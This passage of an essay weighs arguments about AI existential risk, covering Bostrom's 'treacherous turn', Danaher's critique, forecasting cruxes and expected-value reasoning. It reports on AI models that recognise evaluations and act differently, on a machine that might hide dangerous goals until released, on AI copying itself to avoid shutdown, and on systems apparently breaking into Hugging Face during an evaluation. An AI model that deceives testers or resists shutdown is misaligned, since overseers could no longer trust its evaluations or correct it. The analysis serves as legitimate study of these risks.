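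A claim that needs an excuse for a failed prediction also becomes less probable. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 30 percent chance of being true, its main prediction fails, and the claim can survive only if some excuse with a 20 percent probability is true. Assuming the prediction was certain to fail if the claim was false, the claim's probability should fall to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.7), or about 8 percent. The same applies to sceptics. If someone says that only a truly intelligent machine could play chess well, then loses to a machine and decides that chess never required intelligence, his own view becomes harder to believe.

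### The charge that belief in the singularity is faith

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Joy's critic Selmer Bringsjord and Alexander Bringsjord argue that people who expect the singularity have no evidence at all. Their framework comes from the philosophy of religion and covers belief in things that are "weighty" and "unseen", as in the New Testament's description of faith as certainty about what we do not see. A fuller version adds that the event is "temporally removed", or far away in time, and leaves open whether the singularity will happen.

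Bringsjord and Bringsjord recognise three bases for believing in the singularity. Rationalists demand a deductive proof or argument, empiricists demand direct perception of the thing itself, and fideists believe without evidence or even against it. Nobody has perceived the singularity, and they think the abstract arguments for it fail, so they conclude that its believers are fideists. They add that the facts we do perceive count against it, again using the toddler as their example.

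These three bases leave out most of the evidence people use. Nobody can prove that a large earthquake will strike California this century, and nobody has perceived it, but seismologists have good evidence for expecting one, including the record of past earthquakes and the strain building up along the faults. It would be absurd to call their belief faith. Every belief about the future lacks proof, which is a much less serious failing than lacking evidence.

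Bringsjord and Bringsjord could reply that they also describe a moderate rationalism, which asks only for an "evident" argument. If a strong inductive argument is enough, the seismologists meet that standard. But then the dispute about the singularity is over how strong the evidence is. Thorstad treats it that way, without needing to accuse anyone of faith.

The toddler example is out of date, and it also undermines the argument it was meant to support. If machines' failure to converse is evidence against the singularity, their success must be evidence for it. Suppose a reader in 2011 gave the singularity a 20 percent chance, and gave machines a 90 percent chance of conversing well by 2026 if it was coming and a 60 percent chance if it wasn't. Continued failure would have lowered her estimate to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.32), or about 6 percent. Since machines do now converse well, she should raise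 it to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27 percent. Other numbers would change the size of this modest increase, but she would still have to raise her estimate if failure would have lowered it.

The charge does fit some people. Anyone who would stay just as confident after every missed date and failed prediction holds the belief on faith, even if other people have evidence for it.

### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

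In 2015 the legal scholar John Danaher drew a narrower comparison with religion in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. He granted many of the pessimists' claims and said he wanted to "debug" their argument. He criticized one step in the argument of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

Bostrom argues that the first superintelligent machine might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that most goals would give the machine a reason to acquire resources people need. Critics can answer that engineers could keep the machine in a closed, simulated environment, test it many times, and release it only if it always behaved well. Bostrom replies that an unfriendly machine might behave well in order to get released, then turn on people once they could no longer stop it. He calls this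 the "treacherous turn". If he is right, we can't infer from a machine's good behaviour in tests that it is safe.

Danaher noticed that Bostrom argues in the same way as some theists who answer the problem of evil. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a deer dying slowly in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. He argued that its suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, and that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering. Sceptical theists reply that suffering that seems pointless may not be, because God may have reasons that our limited minds cannot grasp. Bostrom also appeals to a mind much greater than ours to reject an inference from how things seem to how they are.

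This move may create a moral problem for the theists. Danaher describes someone who comes across a badly injured child tied to a tree. Obviously he should help. But if he has no idea which sufferings serve a greater good, then for all he knows this one does, and he has lost his reason for untying the child. Sceptical theists dispute this, and Danaher doesn't judge who is right.

He then looks for a similar cost in Bostrom's case. If a machine could hide how intelligent it is, a dangerous one might already exist. Danaher suggests Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, which might be biding their time. From here he draws two opposite conclusions:

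- The first is a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that rejects an idea because it leads to absurd results. It is absurd to suspect Watson, so we should abandon or revise the idea of the treacherous turn and go on trusting careful tests. Danaher compares Bostrom's doubt to David Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which everyone sensibly ignores in daily life.
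- The second is an argument *a fortiori*, meaning "with even greater reason". If Bostrom is right to take such possibilities seriously, he isn't worried enough. People should stop all AI research and hope that no existing machine has already begun to deceive them.

Danaher declines to choose, but in setting out the first argument he complains of an "absurdly low modal standard" in the debate, because merely possible scenarios take on enormous practical importance once someone assumes a superintelligence. He wants both sides to say what the standard should be.

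Both conclusions depend on reading Bostrom as saying that good behaviour in tests is no evidence of safety. Danaher gives several reasons for this reading but admits that Bostrom may not mean it. A weaker reading, that good behaviour is limited evidence of safety, is more plausible. Suppose 10 percent of new systems are dangerous. Half of the dangerous ones hide it and pass every test, the other half fail any given test half the time, and safe systems always pass. After a system passes one test, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10 percent to about 7.7 percent. After it passes ten, the chance is about 5.3 percent, and further tests of the same kind hardly lower it, because almost all the remaining dangerous systems are ones that always pass.

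On these numbers, testing is useful but has a limit, and neither of Danaher's conclusions follows. The limit depends on how many dangerous systems can pass every test, which is a question of fact. Hume's sunrise is also a poor comparison, because the sun's behaviour does not depend on whether astronomers are watching. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had caught the company by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and the discovery did not lead people to conclude that tests were worthless or that they should give up cars.

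### When models recognise a test

In 2015 the treacherous turn was a thought experiment. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated, and that this makes them less likely to act covertly.

This weakens Danaher's first argument, since it is no longer absurd to suspect that a model behaves differently in tests than elsewhere. Researchers can also estimate the difference and correct for it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the tasks it classifies as tests and 4 percent of the others, and that it correctly classifies half of all tests. Testers will then measure a rate of 2.5 percent, while the rate in ordinary use will be closer to 4 percent.

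However, the finding doesn't confirm Bostrom's scenario. A model may recognise a test simply because it resembles texts from its training, and it may behave better under observation without having any long-term plan. The systems that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't fit his scenario either, because they misbehaved during an evaluation.

Bostrom allowed for a "conception of deception", a brief moment before a machine realises that it should hide its intentions, when people might still catch it. Danaher treats this as the scenario's only source of hope. Today's models may be at a comparable stage, because researchers can still catch many of them noticing a test. Nobody can measure how often a model notices without leaving a trace, so the observed rate is a minimum. A low rate in a much more capable model could mean that it rarely recognises tests, or that it has become better at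 not showing it.

### Turning the claim into questions with dates

Believers and sceptics can agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this after its 2022 tournament, in which neither side had persuaded the other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how they brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptical about the danger from AI, nine of them superforecasters and two experts. The other eleven were concerned experts, whom the researchers found through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

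The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Nobody can check that forecast soon, so participants looked for "cruxes", nearer events that would change their estimates. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. For the best of these, each person estimated how likely the event was and how they would judge the long-term danger if it happened.

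Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. She gives a 35 percent chance that by 2030 some AI system will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7 percent. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average out to her present 20 percent, as consistency requires. By her numbers, the event is about 1.6 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't.

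The table gives some of the real questions and the median answers. Before considering any of these questions, the concerned group put the danger at 25 percent and the sceptics at 0.1 percent. "Alignment" is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned / sceptics | Danger if it happens: concerned / sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
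| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the danger. | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more. | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment. | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year. | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
| American economic growth averages at least 4% a year. | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% |

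The question about evaluators was among the best for narrowing the disagreement between the groups. A positive answer would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, and a negative one would slightly reassure the concerned group. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents, 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points on average. A positive answer requires evaluators to conclude that AI systems can do all three things, so the attack on Hugging Face does not settle the question by itself.

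Economic growth changed neither median, although people often argue about AI as if it should. Many participants didn't see growth as clearly related to the danger, and many thought 4 percent growth wouldn't be very surprising.

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This can be reasonable, since a sceptic may assume that superforecasters would raise their estimates only if they had learned something important. But the question doesn't identify what they would have learned. It helps people predict their own opinions, but with a crux about what machines do, researchers would also know what to look for.

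Someone who thinks the danger is small should expect his estimate to change little, partly because of arithmetic. If he puts the danger at 0.1 percent, he can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance that he will later put it above 1 percent, because those cases alone would bring the average of his possible future estimates above 0.1 percent.

### How far the two sides moved

By the end, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's had fallen from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited how governments and the public had responded to the dangers of AI, which had become a prominent issue after the release of GPT-4. So the arguments themselves moved people even less than the changes in the medians suggest.

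Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why the two groups still disagreed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. It is also not unusual for opponents to end an adversarial collaboration without agreeing. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported that they hadn't, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

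The groups did learn where they disagreed. Both thought AI would very likely surpass people at more than 95 percent of economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance to a broader set of disasters, including AI causing the population to halve, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. Much of the disagreement about 2100 is therefore about speed. The concerned group also gave a 32 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity by 2100, and the sceptics gave 1 percent, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

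They also trusted different kinds of reasoning. The concerned group started from the idea that a more intelligent species often drives others to extinction, as Moravec had. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted long chains of theoretical argument. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggested that the concerned group had to rely on theory, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory to explain it. Another replied that this may be so, but long arguments about the future are usually wrong. Both points are fair. Needing a theory doesn't make it true, which is a good reason to look for parts that people can test before 2100.

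Some evidence suggests that parts of the disagreement over extinction risk can be tested. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract and compare the reasoning of optimists and pessimists on Lex Fridman's podcast. On extinction risk, about 40 percent of the underlying disagreements were about what causes what, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about present facts and 11 percent about values. The sample comes from a single podcast, and the models had to infer values that speakers often left unstated. But Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two sides differed mainly in their expectations, which are easier to test than values.

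Among other pairs, Koçak and colleagues compare the AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure. Researchers can follow the first disagreement year by year by comparing how quickly new abilities and new safeguards appear. The second is harder to settle, because people can learn from small failures but cannot safely stage the kind that Yampolskiy fears.

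## Working out the probability that remains when the argument fails

Researchers may need decades to settle disagreements like the one between LeCun and Yampolskiy. In the meantime, a reader who finds Joy's argument poor still has to decide how likely its conclusion is. Her estimate should fall somewhere between zero and the probability that Joy or his sources suggest. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) give a formula for working it out in *Probing the Improbable*, though they devised it for the opposite case, in which scientists calculate that a catastrophe is almost impossible.

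### The formula

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. The catastrophe can happen in two ways, either with the argument sound or with the argument unsound. These exclude each other, so we can add their probabilities:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A)

The probability that two statements are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing "given" as a vertical bar, we get:

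P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

Scientists who publish a risk estimate give only P(X | A), because their calculation assumes that their argument is right. Suppose they put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we allow only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, we still put the chance of catastrophe at only one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives one in a million for the second half of the formula, and the total is just over that, about a thousand times the published figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much better explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

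One flaw per thousand arguments is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study which estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are also never retracted.

Extra uncertainty could lower a moderate estimate, but it will almost always raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any number we might put in for P(X | not-A) is higher than that. The correction hardly matters for moderate risks, where it might turn 10 percent into 10.001 percent. The formula also applies to the paper that proposes it. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that we should take published figures at face value, the estimate in the example comes to about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

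### Theory, model and calculation

To judge how likely an argument is to be sound, it helps to ask where it could go wrong. Ord and colleagues separate its theory (the general background science), its model (the way somebody applied the theory to this problem) and its calculations. If T, M and C mean that each of these is good enough for the purpose, then:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

All three kinds of failure have happened to very able people. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics but had left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model.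 NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

If a risk assessment has a 99 percent chance of having an adequate theory, a 90 percent chance of having an adequate model and a 99 percent chance of having correct calculations, the chance that all three are sound is about 88 percent. That leaves roughly one chance in eight that something is wrong. Joy's argument about robots contains hardly any calculation. Its theory is that enough computing power brings intelligence, and its model is Moravec's picture of robots and people competing like mammals on a continent. The model is weaker than the theory, and checking Joy's arithmetic on chips does not strengthen it.

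### The particle colliders

Physicists faced a question of this kind before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York. Some people feared that it might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. An influential paper put the risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation. The argument was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions in space for billions of years without destroying the stars.

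The paper needed about 30 steps to reach its conclusion. If each had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk the paper reported. The argument did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out when the collider had already been running for five years. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, whatever the laws of nature are, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they arrived at an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year, so the paper's conclusion was apparently still true.

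The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider was black holes. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) describes how the reassurances changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that this one might. A 2003 safety report said that any black holes would evaporate at once, but the following year a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that black holes would evaporate; that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger; and that any neutral, stable ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

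Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails, but they don't think it is enough. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the product of P(X | not-A) and P(not-A) must stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent, and they see no good reason to assume it is that low.

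Ord and colleagues may be too pessimistic here. For a mistake in the safety analysis to lead to disaster, it would also have to be physically possible for a collider to destroy the Earth, and most mistakes in a physics paper don't make that more likely. They say that nobody should worry about dropping a pencil, because without a plausible mechanism it is just as likely that *not* dropping it would end the world. The comparison isn't exact, since there is a proposed mechanism for a collider disaster. The collider's years of operation without disaster hardly test their figures, because a disaster with a one in ten million chance would almost certainly not have happened anyway.

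### An argument for doom

When somebody argues that a catastrophe is very likely, doubt about the argument pulls the estimate down instead of up. Let X now be human extinction by 2100 from any cause. Suppose a reader thinks extinction would have a probability of 0.9 if Joy's argument about robots were sound and 0.01 if it weren't, and gives the argument a 5 percent chance of being sound. Then:

P(X) = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.045 + 0.0095 = 0.0545

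So she still gives extinction a probability of about 5.5 percent, even though she thinks the argument almost certainly fails. Most of that comes from the small chance that the argument is sound. If she lowers that chance to 0.1 percent, the result is 0.0009 + 0.00999, or about 1.1 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that extinction happens even though the argument fails.

The two cases correspond roughly to an unsupported premise and a refuted one. If a critic shows that Joy gave no reason to expect self-copying robots, the reader should go back to the probability she would have given such robots without his argument, which may be low but needn't be tiny. If the critic shows that such robots are impossible, P(A) falls almost to zero.

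P(X | not-A) also depends on which premise the critic refutes. If Bringsjord is right that a person isn't software, arguments such as Carlsmith's are unaffected, so P(X | not-A) stays at about 1 percent. If somebody instead showed that machines can never surpass people at the tasks that bring power, most other arguments about AI would fail as well. P(X | not-A) might then drop to 0.4 percent, and the total to about 0.5 percent.

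Carlsmith's product of about 5 percent is only the first of two terms in the total probability. Someone who accepts it and assigns a 3 percent chance to a comparable catastrophe in the remaining cases should estimate a total of about 8 percent.

### Where the remaining probability comes from

In these examples I put the chance of extinction at 1 percent if Joy's argument is unsound, and that number needs a source. Part of the chance comes from natural dangers, which people have faced throughout their history. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that humanity is still here to estimate how large this part could be. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). A value of μ that would have made our survival so far very unlikely is probably wrong.

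| Record of survival | Yearly risk | Risk per century | Chance of surviving so long at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% | About 1 in a million |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% | 1 in 10 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 0.011% | 1 in 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true risk may be well below them. The first is nearly certain and the other two are more tentative.

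Only survivors can do the calculation, so the method could have the same flaw as the cosmic-ray argument. But in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' main model, this bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. They argue that if the risk were very high, the few species that survived long enough to study their past would mostly have done so early and would look back on a short history, whereas ours is long. This argument fails if intelligent observers *must* take about 200,000 years to develop, but they find that implausible, partly because signs of modern human behaviour appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. The limits also fit other evidence, such as the survival of *Homo erectus* for over 1.7 million years.

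This calculation doesn't cover new technologies. It works only for dangers that have stayed constant or declined, and our ancestors survived 200,000 years without nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or capable machines. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk in 1962 was at least one in 3,000, over four times their most cautious limit. Some natural dangers may have grown too. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a warning by Seth Baum that the estimate leaves out the fragility of modern civilisation, which depends on long supply chains that earlier humans did without.

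On the middle row of the table, nature accounts for at most about a tenth of our 1 percent. The rest has to come from other arguments about things people make, and experts disagree widely about those. For engineered diseases, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that Toby Ord estimates the chance of extinction this century at one in 30, while Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie consider it extremely low. Some of the probability should also go to dangers nobody has thought of, which is a different problem from not knowing the odds of events we can already list. *Dark Speculation* (2025) calls this condition "radical uncertainty", a term from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. The paper applies the term to advanced AI, but it also fits Kelvin's ignorance of radioactivity.

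A reader who adds up other arguments should also check that they don't share the premise that failed. If Joy's argument fails because machines will never run factories without human help, any other argument that depends on machines doing so deserves less weight too.

### When poor arguments count against a conclusion

So far the failure of an argument has only removed support for its conclusion, but sometimes it is also evidence that the conclusion is false. The neighbour who predicted trouble with your boiler because trouble comes in threes knew nothing about boilers, so his bad reason wasn't evidence either way. But if a heating engineer who would love to sell you a new boiler inspects yours for an hour and can give no better reason for replacing it, your boiler is probably fine.

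We can put numbers on this. Suppose that able people have tried hard to show that robots will wipe out humanity. If the claim is true, there is a 0.5 chance that they would still produce only poor arguments, because the future is hard to reason about. If it is false, the chance is 0.9. A reader who began with a probability of 1 percent should now go down to:

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.9) = 0.005 / 0.896, or about 0.56 percent

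This nearly halves her estimate, but only because good arguments would have been much more likely if the claim were true. Joy's essay alone is weaker evidence, because he was writing for a magazine about a field that wasn't his and might well have argued poorly whether or not the claim was true. If the chance of a poor argument is 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.95 when it is false, the estimate falls only from 1 percent to about 0.95 percent. Poor arguments from many advocates add less evidence than they seem to when the advocates repeat one another, as Joy repeated Kurzweil and Moravec. Carlsmith and others have also now produced better arguments than Joy's, so it is no longer true that able advocates have only poor ones.

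How the arguments reached the reader matters even more. In an example with the same chances of 0.5 and 0.9, ten people have each produced an argument independently.

- If a critic shows her only the worst of the ten, it will almost certainly be poor whether or not the claim is true. She learns practically nothing from it.
- If the advocates show her only the best of the ten and it is poor, all ten must be poor. The chance of that is about 0.001 if the claim is true and 0.35 if it is false, so her 1 percent should fall to about 0.003 percent.
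- If the advocates' best argument is good, she should be less impressed than she would be by a good argument picked at random. A random good argument would raise her estimate from 1 percent to almost 5 percent, while the best of ten raises it only to about 1.5 percent.

Real arguments are never fully independent, so the second result is far too extreme, but its direction is right. Magazines and newspapers select arguments differently, for vividness. Joy's essay became famous because of who he was and how alarming it was, so it was probably neither the best nor the worst case anyone could have made in 2000.

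The same reasoning applies to people who say that something is safe. Johnson suggests that the collider's changing safety case could be a sign of research aimed at a fixed result, and notes that John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on one of the reports, called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion". If an organisation would publish a reassuring report whatever the truth, the report's existence is no evidence of safety, though its contents may be. But Ellis said this because he thought the argument from cosmic rays had already answered every new worry, and other physicists can check that claim regardless of who employs them.

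### The objection that the numbers are meaningless

All of these calculations need numbers that nobody has measured. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on such numbers. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough to count. The second is to extrapolate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use physics to reason from small asteroid impacts to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. The third is personal judgment, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

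Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't justify trusting the judgment, because ordinary scoring can't detect people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always states it, while the other never gives a figure below 1 percent. With the Brier score, it would take around a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. They don't object to forecasts as an academic exercise, but they think a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, which a guess doesn't provide.

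They correctly object that no model can be used to calculate the chance that the model itself is wrong, so P(A) and P(X | not-A) will always be guesses. We can use the formula to see which guesses produce a result and to keep them consistent with one another, but they remain guesses. The second decimal place in a figure such as 5.45 percent is therefore meaningless and makes the figure look more exact than it is.

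But a government that refuses to estimate a danger must still decide how much to spend on it. If it spends nothing, it is acting as though the danger were too small to be worth the money. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments should do something, and recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay, asked whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and a policy should also hold up if the risk turns out to be high. This is a fair criticism of their recommendation, though it doesn't make anyone's estimate more reliable.

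Another comment under the essay raises a problem that better data wouldn't solve. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth, the chance of extinction might be low because people would try to deflect it. If a government then cut the deflection budget because the estimate was low, the estimate would become too low. Many people who estimate the risk from AI don't state which precautions they are assuming, though they need to for the same reason.

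### Ranges and break-even values

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is to state a range instead of a single number. In an example from *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), an evaluator says that a model has between a 25 and a 50 percent chance of producing inaccurate information, where she might have said 40. For Joy's argument, if P(X | A) stays at 0.9, P(A) lies between 0.1 and 5 percent, and P(X | not-A) lies between 0.1 and 3 percent, the residual probability is between about 0.2 and 7.4 percent. The range is wide, but someone who accepts it can reject both John Leslie's 30 percent and a claim that the danger is one in a million. The endpoints are still judgments, and people who disagree about them will get different answers.

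In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) goes further and separates the evidence for a claim from the evidence against it. He imagines a die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four can have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between them measures your ignorance. You might reasonably give a single probability of 1/3, but someone who heard only that number couldn't tell that you hadn't seen half the die.

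The method suits failed arguments well because it distinguishes a premise that lacks support from one that has evidence against it, whereas a single low probability could describe either. Lohn describes a witness who is 80 percent reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The testimony justifies a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt, but the other 20 percent is not evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right. Similarly, a premise with no evidence for or against it has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1. If a critic then produces evidence that justifies a Belief of 0.9 that the premise is false, its Plausibility drops to 0.1.

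Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned experts in the 2023 project, whose estimates differed 250-fold, might in principle have agreed completely on the strength of the evidence *for* a catastrophe and differed only over the evidence against it and how much they didn't know. Nobody asked them, so we can't tell. He admits that experts would still be trying "to quantify the unknowable", and that different rules for combining their answers can give very different results. A Plausibility close to 1 is easy to misread as a high risk, when it may only mean that nobody has evidence either way.

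The other reply starts from the decision. Instead of asking how likely the catastrophe is, we ask how likely it would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. Ord and colleagues reasoned in this way when they worked out the most that society could accept from the collider. If a precaution costs *c*, removes a fraction *r* of the risk, and the catastrophe would cost *L*, it breaks even at a probability of:

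p = c / (r × L)

Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that we count the catastrophe as a loss of $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. That is obviously too little for extinction. Here are three invented precautions:

| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research programme | $100 million | 1% | 0.01% |
| A system of inspections | $500 billion | 25% | 2% |
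| A broad ban | $5 trillion | 50% | 10% |

Our range was 0.2 to 7.4 percent. The research programme is worth funding at every probability in that range, and the ban isn't worth it at any of them, so people who disagree about the probability can still agree on both. Only the decision about inspections depends on the actual probability within the range, so more evidence would be most useful there. When nobody can estimate the final probability precisely, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends much the same approach of finding out which assumptions matter and which measures work under all plausible assumptions.

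The break-even value depends heavily on *L*. If we count the loss as a hundred times larger, every figure in the last column falls a hundredfold, and even the ban passes. The break-even value also depends on *r*, which may be harder to estimate than the danger itself. If restricting AI would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, then *r* is negative for the ban, and no estimate of the danger would justify it on these grounds.

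## Deciding whether high stakes lower the standard of evidence

If we count extinction as a large enough loss, the expected benefits of even a broad ban on research can equal its harms when the probability is tiny. A reader who rejects most of Joy's reasoning would be partly right to conclude that people should still do what he asked because the whole species is at stake. But such high stakes can also tempt readers to stop caring how good the argument is.

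### Price's principle

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was answering a *Nature* editorial that called talk of an AI doomsday fearmongering and told people to stop it. He objects that the editors dismissed the warnings of leading researchers without the expertise, or the near-certainty, needed to dismiss so large a danger. He doesn't try to show that AI is dangerous.

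His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the boosters' O-ring seals, warned that the seals might fail in the cold. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had predicted "a catastrophe of the highest order" in a memo six months earlier. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. One NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation, another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, and the managers gave in.

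NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 space shuttle launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 Challenger accident, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in the program's 135 flights, or about one in 68.

Price wants a much stricter limit for AI and bases a rough one on commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the risk people should accept from AI that could threaten the species.

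The figure is hard to apply because AI has no equivalent of a flight. If the limit applies to each new system, and companies release 1,000 systems a year for a century, the total risk comes to about 1 percent. If it applies to all AI systems together, it allows 800 expected deaths in a population of eight billion, close to the 1,000 that Ord and colleagues supposed society might accept from a particle collider. The comparison also leaves out the benefits. Passengers accept the danger of flying because they want to get somewhere, and the acceptable risk from AI should likewise depend partly on what people would gain from it.

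### Two kinds of mistake

Price's principle rests on inductive risk, the harm that could come from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. He thought that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

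Heather Douglas, whom Price quotes, applies the same idea to institutions. Emergency rooms examine many healthy people so that they miss as few heart attacks as possible. Criminal courts let some guilty people go in order to convict as few innocent ones as possible.

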